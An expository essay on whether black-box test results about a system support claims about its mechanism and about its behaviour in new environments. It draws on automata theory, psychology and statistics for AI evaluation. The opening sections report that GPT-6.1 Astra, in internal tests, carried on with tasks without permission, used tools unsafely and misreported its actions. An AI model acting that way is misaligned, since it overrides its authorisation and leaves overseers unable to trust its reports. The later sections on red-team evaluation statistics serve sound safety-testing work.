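# Behavioural Findings and Mechanistic Explanation: Can Black-Box Results About a System Be Trusted in New Environments?

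## What does a behavioural test find, and what does a mechanistic explanation add?

A behavioural test, or black-box test, examines only a system's inputs and outputs. Examples include timing a rat in a maze, or giving a language model a thousand programming problems and counting the programs that work. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts inside the system, what each does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. The difference matters in AI because decisions about releasing a model rest largely on behavioural tests. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) reports that developers and regulators use tests of what a system can do to judge whether it is safe to deploy, and that several key provisions of the European Union's AI Act incorporate benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

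OpenAI took two such decisions in September 2026. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability on its own scale. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI strengthened its protections and planned to keep the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). At the end of the month it shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal account, reports that in internal tests the model had sometimes carried on with a task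 without asking permission, used external tools where this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The original report did not name them (Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026), so outsiders cannot judge how closely they resembled ordinary use.

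OpenAI responded to the cyber finding, which concerned what a model can do, by restricting access. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after findings about what that model tends to do.

### Capacity, incapacity and propensity

A capacity, which AI researchers mostly call a "capability", is something a system can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does it in a given test. An incapacity finding is a conclusion, drawn from failure on tests, that a system lacks a capacity. A propensity is how often a system tends to act in a certain way in a given environment.

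The phrase "under suitable conditions" makes a capacity harder to establish than it sounds. The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in *Functional analysis* (1975) that to credit an object with a disposition is to claim that its behaviour follows a lawlike regularity. To call sugar soluble, for example, is to claim that it would dissolve if someone put it in water. A capacity claim therefore covers occasions that nobody has observed, so a tester who makes one goes beyond the data.

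How far a capability claim goes beyond the test result depends on the definition of capability, and current papers differ. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, so the claim barely goes beyond the test. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if a model's score *m*, averaged over a range of queries *q* and prompts *p*, stays significantly above a baseline τ even when the wording changes slightly. This average is written E[*m*(*q*, *p*)]. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) define a capability as a hidden property of the system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether a model has a capability, because they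 define the term differently. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), complained that the field had not examined the notion at all.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* also distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through further training. To say that a model is incapable of a task is to claim that the capability is absent, but a model can also fail a test when the capability is only latent.

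Propensities have to be measured differently from abilities. In item response theory, a statistical theory of test scores, a common model gives the probability that a test-taker succeeds on an item as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)). Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the probability rises as ability passes difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the probability of success in this model, but too much or too little of a propensity can. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two such curves, σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ)), and rescale the product, so that success is likely only when the propensity θ lies between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. One of their items offers $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, or $500 with a probability of 1%. The middle option has the highest expected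 value, at $15. A reckless system picks the $500 option and a timid one picks the $10, so both get the item wrong, although either might be able to do the arithmetic.

GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have presented a problem of this kind. Jain said that it had improved on "laziness", the habit of easing off when a task gets hard, and Mint describes OpenAI as having to weigh persistence against unauthorised action. Propensities also shift with instructions. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), evaluators use system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to push a model along a scale from −3 to +3. A measured propensity therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and there may be no single value for the model itself.

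### Competence and performance

Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between humans and machines. For example, a teacher might set ten problems to test whether her pupils can multiply two-digit numbers. One boy gets them all right because he has memorised the answers from the back of the textbook. One girl gets most of them wrong because every 3 looks like an 8 on her faint photocopy, though her answers are correct for the numbers she thought she saw. The marks overrate the boy's ability and underrate the girl's, and the teacher can't detect either error from the marks alone.

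A model can fail a test item for reasons other than a lack of ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists random instability in the model's output, ambiguous wording, and faults in the software that extracts the answer, and concludes that a single failed item is not enough to diagnose the cause. The cause may also be a propensity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that assigns staff to tasks and performs badly because of gender or age bias, though it finds the best assignment whenever those details are missing.

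Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, point out that sceptics about language models mostly use the distinction to discount successes, whereas researchers who study human cognition use it to excuse failures. They think both uses may apply to language models. They also note the worry that, without evidence of its own, a hypothesis about what got in the way of performance can be used to protect a favoured theory from any result. The teacher has such evidence for thinking the girl could have answered correctly, since the photocopy can be inspected and her wrong answers follow a pattern. The boy's marks raise the matching doubt about construct validity, which is whether the sheet measured multiplication at all.

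### From sub-capacities to working parts

Functional analysis explains a capacity by breaking it into simpler ones. In Cummins's classic account, the analyst looks for simpler capacities, of the system or of its components, that together amount to the original capacity when exercised in an organised way. "Organised" means that the steps could be written as a program or a flow chart. An assembly line can make a product because each station does one limited task and the tasks follow in the right order. Someone who can't cook can bake a cake from a recipe because no single instruction demands special skill. Long multiplication can likewise be broken into reading digits, multiplying single digits, carrying, and adding columns. For Cummins, such an analysis explains more when the sub-capacities are much simpler than the whole and different in kind from it, so that most of the explanation lies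 in how they are organised. By this standard, saying that the circulatory system makes a throbbing noise because the heart throbs explains very little.

Researchers can test a functional analysis without looking inside the system. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this for models that take images as well as text. It lists the prerequisites of a task and measures the probability of success with no help, with the prerequisites correctly supplied, and with them deliberately falsified. If supplying correct prerequisites sharply raises that probability, the model was probably failing at one of them. The teacher could do the same by reading the digits aloud to the girl.

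However, a functional analysis yields only a "how-possibly" model, which describes what the system must be able to do but not how it does it. *Ecological Mechanistic Research and Modelling* (Wilson, 2022) illustrates this limit with an example from the psychology of memory and language. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland proposed a neural network that used a single process to account for how children learn regular and irregular past tenses. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a model that used symbolic rules and two processes. For years, each camp found data that the other's model could not handle and adjusted its own model to fit, without resolving the dispute.

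A mechanistic or "how-actually" explanation has to name parts that exist. Wilson gives four signs that a part is real, taken from the philosopher Carl Craver: the part's properties cluster stably, more than one method detects it, researchers can use it to change other components, and it is plausible in a system of that kind. None of these is a strict threshold. Wilson's example is taking apart an alarm clock with a hammer or a screwdriver. Both produce pieces, but the hammer's pieces do not explain why the clock rings at the same time every morning.

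The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the rules it uses to solve the problem, and the implementation level covers the physical material that carries out those rules. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the levels with a bird, which aims to fly, does so by flapping, and has feathers that affect how the flapping works. Behavioural tests bear most directly on the computational level. A successful functional analysis identifies the algorithm, and a mechanistic explanation links the algorithm's steps to the parts that perform them. These types of explanation match Marr's levels only loosely, because a mechanism spans at least two of them.

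Systems can match at the computational level and differ below it. Barn owls and gerbils both locate sounds in the dark. In the owl, signals from the two ears pass along lines that delay them by different amounts. Certain cells respond when two signals arrive together, and the position of the responding cell encodes the sound's direction. The gerbil uses a different algorithm and circuitry. A hearing test that both animals pass would not reveal this difference. The teacher's ten sums would not distinguish the boy from a classmate who does long multiplication either, although only the classmate is likely to cope with three-digit numbers. Knowing which method each child uses helps predict how they will do on problems the test left out.

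### Describing the behaviour first

Krakauer and colleagues argue that, in most cases, researchers should study a behaviour carefully before studying how the brain produces it, because otherwise they don't know which of the many patterns inside the brain to look for. Their best example is the owl. Lloyd Jeffress proposed the scheme of delay lines and coincidence detectors in 1948 after analysing the problem that a listening animal faces, and anatomists and physiologists then knew what to search for. They think research on mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another act, went in the wrong order. Researchers concluded from the firing that the watching monkey understands the other's intention, without an independent behavioural test of whether it understands anything.

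Krakauer and colleagues also draw on an experiment in which the right answer was known beforehand. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording took a detailed simulation of a microprocessor running three classic videogames and studied it as neuroscientists study a brain. They disabled simulated transistors, recorded activity across the chip, and applied standard statistical methods to the recordings. Engineers can draw the chip's basic cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions in a simple diagram, yet none of the techniques came close to recovering it. Krakauer and colleagues put much of the blame on too narrow a notion of behaviour, since the data covered ten seconds in which nobody played a game. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would start by studying the scores, the figures on the screen and the responses to the joystick during play. This diagnosis is plausible, but it rests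 on argument rather than a second experiment. The study itself shows that researchers can have complete access to a system, use respectable methods and still fail to understand it.

### Neural networks as an unusual case

In this respect, an artificial neural network is more like the simulated chip than like a brain. Its weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how strongly one unit influences another. Its activations are the values its units take while the network processes an input. Anyone who has a copy of the model can read every weight and record or change every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain.

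Access to a model's internals does not by itself explain its behaviour. Millière and Buckner observe that one could write out a language model in full as a single enormous mathematical function and still learn nothing about why it behaves as it does in a specific context. Explanation is difficult partly because one unit often helps to encode several unrelated concepts, so disabling it disturbs many things at once.

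Researchers therefore look for circuits, which are sets of components that carry out a particular computation, and test them by changing something inside the network (intervention) and watching the output. A common procedure is activation patching. For example, they might run a model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations, then run it on the same sentence about Germany while overwriting one component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that helps determine the answer. Millière and Buckner report that in 2024 much of this work still concerned small models that are easier to interpret. In January 2026, *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* still treated the inner workings of AI systems as unknown and limited its claims to outputs under a stated protocol.

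### Three inferences

Drawing conclusions about a system from test results involves up to three inferences, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

When we infer a capacity or propensity from behaviour, we generalise from particular occasions to what a system can do or tends to do. OpenAI's testers saw GPT-6.1 Astra exceed its authorisation a certain number of times. The claim that the model is prone to this is a generalisation from those occasions, as the claim that the girl could not multiply was a generalisation from ten sums.

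To infer mechanism from behaviour is to infer what produced the outputs. Press accounts called the model "deceptive", which suggests it aimed to mislead. A model that had lost track of its own actions might give the same false report. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* warns that several incompatible explanations of a model's internals can fit the same observations, so it uses words like "deceptive" only as labels for kinds of output.

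Deciding whether to release a model requires predicting its behaviour in one environment from its behaviour in another. OpenAI had intended GPT-6.1 Astra for ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, and had to estimate how the model would behave there from internal tests. An evaluator can try to do this without knowing the mechanism. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. An evaluator who does know the mechanism can reason from it instead, as a teacher who knows that the boy recited his answers will expect him to fail on new sums. But if her only evidence is his marks, she has also had to infer that he was reciting, and a mistake in that inference will make her prediction unreliable.

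## Can input-output tests alone reveal how a system works?

The teacher could not tell the boy's memorised answers from a classmate's long multiplication, but she could set more sums. Mathematicians and psychologists have shown that how much she could learn from them depends heavily on what she already knows about the pupils. Tests alone never single out one mechanism, but they can rule out a great many when combined with a limit on the size of the system or a sound assumption about what each change to the input affects.

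### Ashby's box and Moore's theorem

In the chapter on the "black box" in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), pointed out that a mechanical device and an electrical one can respond in exactly the same way. If their workings are hidden, the two remain "indistinguishable throughout an infinite number of tests applied" (quoted in Nizami, *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, 2020).

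More testing cannot distinguish such a pair, because their outputs never differ. Testers more often face systems that differ on an input nobody has tried. Edward Moore, an American mathematician, studied that case in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, also from 1956. His machines have a finite number of internal states. At each step, a machine shows an output based on its current state, receives an input symbol, and moves to a next state based on the current state and the input. The tester may choose the inputs and read the outputs but may not open the machine.

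Moore proved that for any such machine, and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have given the same results, although some further experiment would tell them apart from the first. The idea of the proof is to build a second machine that copies the first but also counts its inputs. If the longest input sequence in the experiment had *k* symbols, the second machine gives a different output after input *k* + 1. Every recorded result fits both machines. A longer experiment would tell the two apart, but another machine with a higher count would fit the longer record.

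A machine needs states to count, however, so a tester who knows that it has at most *n* states can fully determine its behaviour. Suppose two machines have *n* states each and known starting states. We can pool their 2*n* states and group them by output. We then split any group in which the same input sends some members to one group and some to another, and repeat until nothing splits. If there were only one group at the start, the machines could never differ, so we can assume at least two. Each round adds at least one group, and there can be at most 2*n* groups, so the splitting ends within 2*n* − 2 rounds. States separated by round *r* give different outputs on some sequence of at most *r* inputs, so if the two machines ever differ, they must do so within 2*n* − 2 inputs. Running every sequence of that length from the starting state therefore leaves only one possible behaviour for inputs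 of any length.

This may still be impractical. With ten possible inputs and eight states, there are 10¹⁴ sequences to run, which would take about three years at a million sequences a second.

### A six-digit lock

Suppose a tester has one of two machines. The first always outputs 0. The second outputs 0 until it receives a secret six-digit sequence straight after a reset, and then it outputs 1. There are a million six-digit sequences, so she may need to try them all to find out which machine she has. Failed tries are only weak evidence that she has the first. If she began by thinking the two machines equally likely, and every sequence equally likely to be the secret one, then after 500,000 different sequences have failed she should still give the second machine a probability of one in three.

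Tests can show more if the tester knows how many states the machine has. The six-digit lock needs eight: one for each number of correct digits so far, from none to five, one for being open, and one for having received a wrong digit, which lasts until the next reset. A tester who knows that her machine has six states or fewer can therefore rule out the lock without trying any codes. She can also rule out every other machine that outputs 1 only after six or more digits. The shortest sequence that makes a machine output 1 never takes it through the same state twice, because removing the digits between the two visits would give a shorter sequence that also works. Six digits take a machine through seven states, counting the start, so a machine with at most six states that cannot be made to output 1 within five digits never will. To show that her machine outputs 0 for every input, she needs to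 test only the 100,000 five-digit sequences. If it has at most three states, 100 two-digit sequences are enough.

A system with three bits of memory can have at most eight states, while one with a thousand bytes can have up to 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. Every real computer has a limit on its number of states, but for most software that limit is far too high to help a tester. Random trials can bound how often a system fails on inputs drawn in the same way, but they cannot rule out a rare sequence of inputs that makes it fail.

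The example also assumes that the tester can reset the system. Ashby noted that a tester often cannot return a box to an earlier state at will. For example, no simple manipulation restores an organism that has learned to its untaught condition. Even with very simple machines, a test can destroy the evidence the tester wanted. Nizami works through an example of Moore's with four states, where only the fourth shows a 1. The first and third states both show a 0, and an input of 0 moves the machine from either of them to the fourth. A tester who begins with that input will therefore never learn which of the two the machine started in. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, report that later studies confirmed the difficulty of recovering a machine's initial state, and that this difficulty has served as a discrete model of quantum uncertainty.

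The final state is easier to find than the starting state. Moore showed that a tester who has the full table of an *n*-state machine, in which no two states behave alike, can always determine its final state with an experiment of length *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Anatoly Karatsuba reduced this length to (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 + 1 and proved that some machines need an experiment that long. Testers of language models have an advantage over people who study animals, because they can reload the same weights and start again as often as they like.

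### What complete behavioural data would settle

Even a tester who knew a machine's output for every possible input sequence would not know its internal structure. Calude and colleagues define a strict kind of simulation, in which each state of one machine has a counterpart in the other with the same output, and counterparts always move to counterparts. A looser, behavioural kind requires only that the outputs match. They give an example of two ten-state machines with a single input symbol. Each simulates the other behaviourally, but neither simulates the other strictly. No input-output test can tell the two apart, even though their internal transitions do not match.

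Complete input-output data would determine the smallest machine with a given behaviour, which is found by merging all the states that would give the same outputs on every possible input sequence. Calude and colleagues prove that this machine is unique, apart from how its states are labelled. The machine that always outputs 0 reduces to a single state, however many it was built with, while the lock cannot be reduced below eight. Anything that behaves like the lock therefore has at least eight distinct internal conditions, whether it is made of cogs or silicon, but the outputs do not show how it realises them or what else it contains.

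### Lookup tables and translated representations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation that would fit into, say, an hour. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass any hour-long test of conversation, yet Block held that it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

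Nobody could build the machine, because if a judge can choose among a million sentences at each of ten turns, the table needs 10⁶⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Block was arguing about what intelligence is, so it may be enough for his purpose that the machine is conceivable. For a tester, though, the size matters. There are 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another, and a determined pupil might memorise them all. For ten-digit numbers there are about 8 × 10¹⁹, so a pupil who reliably solves random problems of that length must be working them out somehow. As with the lock, the test is far more informative when the tester knows from other evidence how much the system could hold.

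A tester who reported that Block's machine can converse for an hour would be right. She would be mistaken if she inferred that it understood English and so expected it to continue into a second hour, for which its table has no entries.

A system can mimic another without being as crude as a lookup table. In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson gave a general recipe for constructing such a mimic, during a dispute about whether people who imagine an object have something like a picture in mind or something like a list of statements. The recipe starts with a theory in which a process *T* operates on one kind of representation. A second theory uses another kind, and a function *f* converts each old representation into its own new one. The new process is *f T f*⁻¹, which means converting back to the old form, doing what *T* did, and converting the result to the new form. The two theories predict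 the same responses. The second system need not carry out these steps one by one. A slide rule, for example, represents each number by a length proportional to its logarithm and multiplies by adding lengths, since log(*xy*) = log *x* + log *y*. A child who multiplies digit by digit gets the same answer, to within the precision of the rule.

Critics objected that conversion takes time, so response times should reveal a mimic. This works only if the tester knows how fast each system's basic steps are, because a mimic that needs more steps can take the same total time if its steps are faster. Anderson thought that only physiological evidence could decide between pictures and statements. Even internal evidence may not settle the question, since more than one circuit can sometimes account for the same behaviour of a neural network.

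### Arguing from a match to a mechanism

Researchers nonetheless often infer a shared mechanism from matching performance. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine this habit in cognitive computational neuroscience, a field that uses artificial neural networks as models of the brain. They reconstruct the usual argument as follows: if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what humans do; this model correlates with the data; therefore it does what humans do. The argument is valid, but they think nobody in the field would defend its first premise when asked, since very different systems can produce the same outputs. Researchers can defend the converse, that a model will correlate with human data if it does what humans do. But using that premise to infer from a correlation that a model does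 what humans do commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it rained because the street is wet.

Guest and Martin also accuse the field of using the first premise only when it helps. Researchers can make a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon by changing the image in ways that no person would notice. Applying the premise consistently would mean counting such errors against the claimed match between network and human, but most researchers conclude instead that the network needs different training or an additional component. Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two mantelpiece clocks that have the same face, one clockwork and one digital. Both give the time, but taking the digital clock apart would not show how the clockwork one runs.

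The criticism is correct as deductive logic. But scientists seldom claim deductive proof, and a successful prediction always supports a theory through an argument of this form. Guest and Martin accept that a good fit is necessary and that data can support a proposed mechanism, and they approve of authors who write that a match "suggests" a model "may" resemble the brain. So the disagreement is about how many rival mechanisms would have produced the same match. They quote the psychologist Dominic Massaro, who complained in 1988 that a single neural network model can simulate results implying mutually exclusive psychological processes. Fitting the data gives such a flexible model very little support. A match is much stronger evidence when the plausible rivals predicted something different.

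### Choosing inputs on which the rivals disagree

In a 1966 study of memory search, Saul Sternberg showed people a short list of digits, then a single digit, and asked whether it had been on the list. Each extra item on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, as one would expect if people check the items one after another, which psychologists call serial search.

James Townsend, a mathematical psychologist, showed in the early 1970s that a parallel search, which checks the items all at once, could produce the same times. Suppose a serial searcher finishes each check at a constant rate *u*, so one check takes 1/*u* on average and four take 4/*u*. A parallel searcher works on all four items at once but divides a fixed total capacity among the unfinished ones, so each item finishes at rate *u*/4. The first completion occurs at rate 4 × *u*/4 = *u*. With three items left, each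 runs at *u*/3, and the next completion again occurs at rate *u*. The waits between completions have the same distribution in both systems, so varying the length of the list cannot distinguish the two systems, however many people take part.

Varying the difficulty of each item can distinguish between kinds of search. In Townsend and Nozawa's 1995 method, the experimenter presents two items and makes each one easy or hard independently of the other, for example by showing it brightly or dimly. The table assumes that an easy item takes 100 milliseconds to process and a hard one 200, and gives the total time in milliseconds under three kinds of search. The last column is the extra time caused by making the second item hard when the first is hard, minus the extra time when the first is easy.

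| Search | Both easy | One hard | Both hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, finishes both items | 200 | 300 | 400 | 0 |
| Parallel, finishes both items | 100 | 200 | 200 | −100 |
| Parallel, stops when one item is finished | 100 | 100 | 200 | +100 |

Real processing times vary from trial to trial, but the averages keep these signs if the two items' times vary independently. The experimenter can therefore learn something about internal organisation from response times alone, provided each change affects only its own item. If both items share one pool of attention, as in the parallel system that mimics serial search, dimming one may slow the other as well, and the sign of the difference no longer reliably indicates how the system is organised. The experimenter needs separate evidence on whether attention works this way.

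### What a capable agent must contain

Behaviour can also reveal what information a system holds. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which does well enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. An outsider can recover this knowledge from the agent's choices alone.

In this setting, an action *a* in state *s* leads to another state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities, accurate to within some margin. The agent is a policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a sequence might require reaching a certain state eventually and then another at the next step. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its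 longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any policy could achieve, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

The tester can extract one of the probabilities by offering the agent a choice of bets. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door, which opens with probability *p* and then swings shut. The robot meets its goal if it presses a red button and the door opens on at most *k* of the next 100 pushes, or if it presses a blue button and the door opens on more than *k*. If *p* is 0.7, red is the better bet when *k* is 90 and blue is better when *k* is 50. The tester offers this choice for many values of *k* and notes where the robot's first move switches from blue to red. If the robot is competent, the switch happens when *k* is close to 100*p*, so the tester can estimate *p* without looking inside the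 robot or watching the door.

Richens and colleagues show that the error in an estimate obtained this way is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with *P* = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. Even if δ is 0.9, the error at depth 501 is at most 0.1, so an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success on very long tasks must still have a fairly accurate model of common events. The bound is less informative for rare events. With *P* = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and depth 501, it is about 0.002, twice the probability itself, so an agent could meet the standard while treating such an event as impossible.

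The competence condition is essential. Older results, such as Leonard Savage's theorem on rational choice, assign beliefs and preferences to any agent whose choices are consistent enough. Richens and colleagues object that one might fit a world model in this way even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Their theorem recovers the true probabilities because the agent has to succeed, and no policy could choose well between such bets for every value of *k* unless it reflected the odds.

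The other conditions are strict. The environment must be finite and fully visible to the agent, its transition probabilities must stay fixed, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must have at least two actions and never randomise. Its goals must also extend beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even an optimal policy yields no information about the transition probabilities.

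*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes two of these conditions. The agent may randomise, provided that δ is below one half. Above that limit, it could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, which would give it at least half the best possible chance of success, and the tester would learn nothing. The environment may also be partly hidden from the agent. In a world where every state looks the same, for example, an optimal agent need only make the right first move and then act at random, and it may achieve its goal without ever detecting that it has. The proof works because the goals refer to the real states of the world. Cifuentes notes that if they referred to the agent's observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

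Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for agents that do not randomise. The tester can ask the robot to choose between betting that the door will open once and betting that it will stay shut *r* times in a row, which amounts to comparing *p* with (1 − *p*)*ʳ*. If an optimal robot prefers betting on three failures to betting on one success, but prefers one success to four failures, then *p* must lie between 0.276 and 0.318. With these bets, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than the 1/√*n* of the original theorem.

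Real agents tend to be good at some goals and bad at others, which violates the requirement that the failure rate hold for every goal. Richens and colleagues tried their method on such agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error fell at about the predicted rate of 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This result is encouraging, but the environment was tiny and the tester could list its states, which isn't possible for a software agent working on the internet. The theorem's premise is also a claim about behaviour on many goals, so a tester has to establish it by testing, although the proof needs only a small set of *n* goals.

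The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model. It does not establish how the agent stores that information or whether the agent uses it to plan. The agent might calculate with a stored table of probabilities, or it might be a giant list of ready-made responses to goals, like Block's machine. A tester could work out the same probabilities from either. The method can also miss an accurate model if the agent plans poorly and so chooses bad bets. A researcher who examines the agent's activations may still find that model.

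Success at many goals in one environment also requires less knowledge than success across different environments. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with a 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. For example, if a boiler's pressure gauge always reads correctly, an agent can pursue any goal involving the pressure and the gauge by knowing how its actions change them together, without knowing whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. If the needle then sticks, an agent that has the causation backwards may conclude from a low reading that the pressure is low, and nobody could have predicted this error from its perfect record with the working gauge.

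## When does a finding carry over to a new environment?

The boiler's agent went wrong because the needle stuck, so the gauge no longer tracked the pressure as it had throughout the earlier record. Any prediction from a test about a new environment depends on some relationship of this kind continuing to hold. The least demanding case is when nothing changes and an evaluator only wants to know what will happen on more inputs of the same sort.

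### More inputs from the same source

Suppose a model fails each request with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, since ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. A tester who sees no failures in *n* requests can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

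After 1,000 requests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the model then handles a million similar requests a day, the test is compatible with as many as 3,000 failures a day. After 100,000 requests without a failure, the bound is 0.003%, or 30 failures a day. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. The bound means that a model with a failure rate above it would have failed at least once in at least 95% of such tests. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

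A test that finds no failures is less reassuring when the failure is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. If one model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%, a clean result on a benchmark of 520 such prompts shifts the odds towards the safer model by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3, and the worse model would complete the benchmark without a failure 59% of the time.

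A larger benchmark would help, but a more discriminating test can need far fewer trials. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert's attack campaign has a 90% chance of success against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards the model being acceptable. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same at the 0.1% rate. The expert may make a hundred attempts during the campaign, but they count as one trial because each builds on the last. The tester also has to measure the 90% by running the campaign on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report such a figure.

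The rule of three requires independent trials, but benchmark prompts often come in families of paraphrases. If each family has *m* prompts and the results within a family have a correlation of ρ, then *n* prompts carry roughly as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand prompts are equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%.

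Evaluators also need to say what they are counting. Anthropic reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts in its published description of Claude 2. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the company did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate that matters to them is the share of responses that are harmful. Kaur points out that this rate can't be calculated from the published numbers.

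None of this applies to inputs from a different source. A thousand random codes will almost certainly leave the six-digit lock shut, but someone who knows the code opens it every time. Kaur makes the general point that a test with no failures is compatible with almost any failure rate in use if the failures are concentrated among inputs that are very rare in the test and constant in real use. An evaluator therefore needs a further assumption that links the two environments.

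### A different mix of tasks

One such assumption is that the new environment contains the same kinds of task in different proportions. Write *P* for probabilities in the test and *P*\* for probabilities in use, and let *y* stand for success and *z* for the kind of task. Then

*P*\*(*y*) = Σ *P*(*y*|*z*) *P*\*(*z*),

where the sum runs over all kinds of task. We take the success rate on each kind from the test and weight it by how common that kind is in use.

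Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of short tasks and 40% of long ones. On a test with 90% short tasks, it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5%. If only 30% of users' tasks are short, its predicted success rate is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 40 = 56.5%. The drop comes entirely from the different mix of tasks, not from a worse model or a mistake in the test.

The correction works only if the success rate within each kind of task stays the same. If long tasks in the test came with complete instructions and long tasks in use do not, success on them might fall from 40% to 20%, and the overall rate would be 42.5%. The formula also doesn't cover kinds of task that the test left out. Suppose use consists of 30% short tasks, 50% long ones, and 20% untested tasks that take a week. At their tested success rates, the short and long tasks contribute 48.5 percentage points. The week-long tasks could add anything from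 0 to 20, so the evaluator can conclude only that the overall rate is between 48.5% and 68.5%.

Economists use the same kind of reweighting to predict the effects of policies. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, objects that reweighting corrects only for differences in the make-up of the populations. Populations can also differ in how strongly a factor affects the outcome, or whether it has any effect. In his example, extra lessons in one place help pupils review what they learned in class. In another, classmates stigmatise pupils who need extra lessons, and those pupils lose confidence and do worse in tests. An economist who adjusted for the number of pupils taking extra lessons would move the prediction in the wrong direction.

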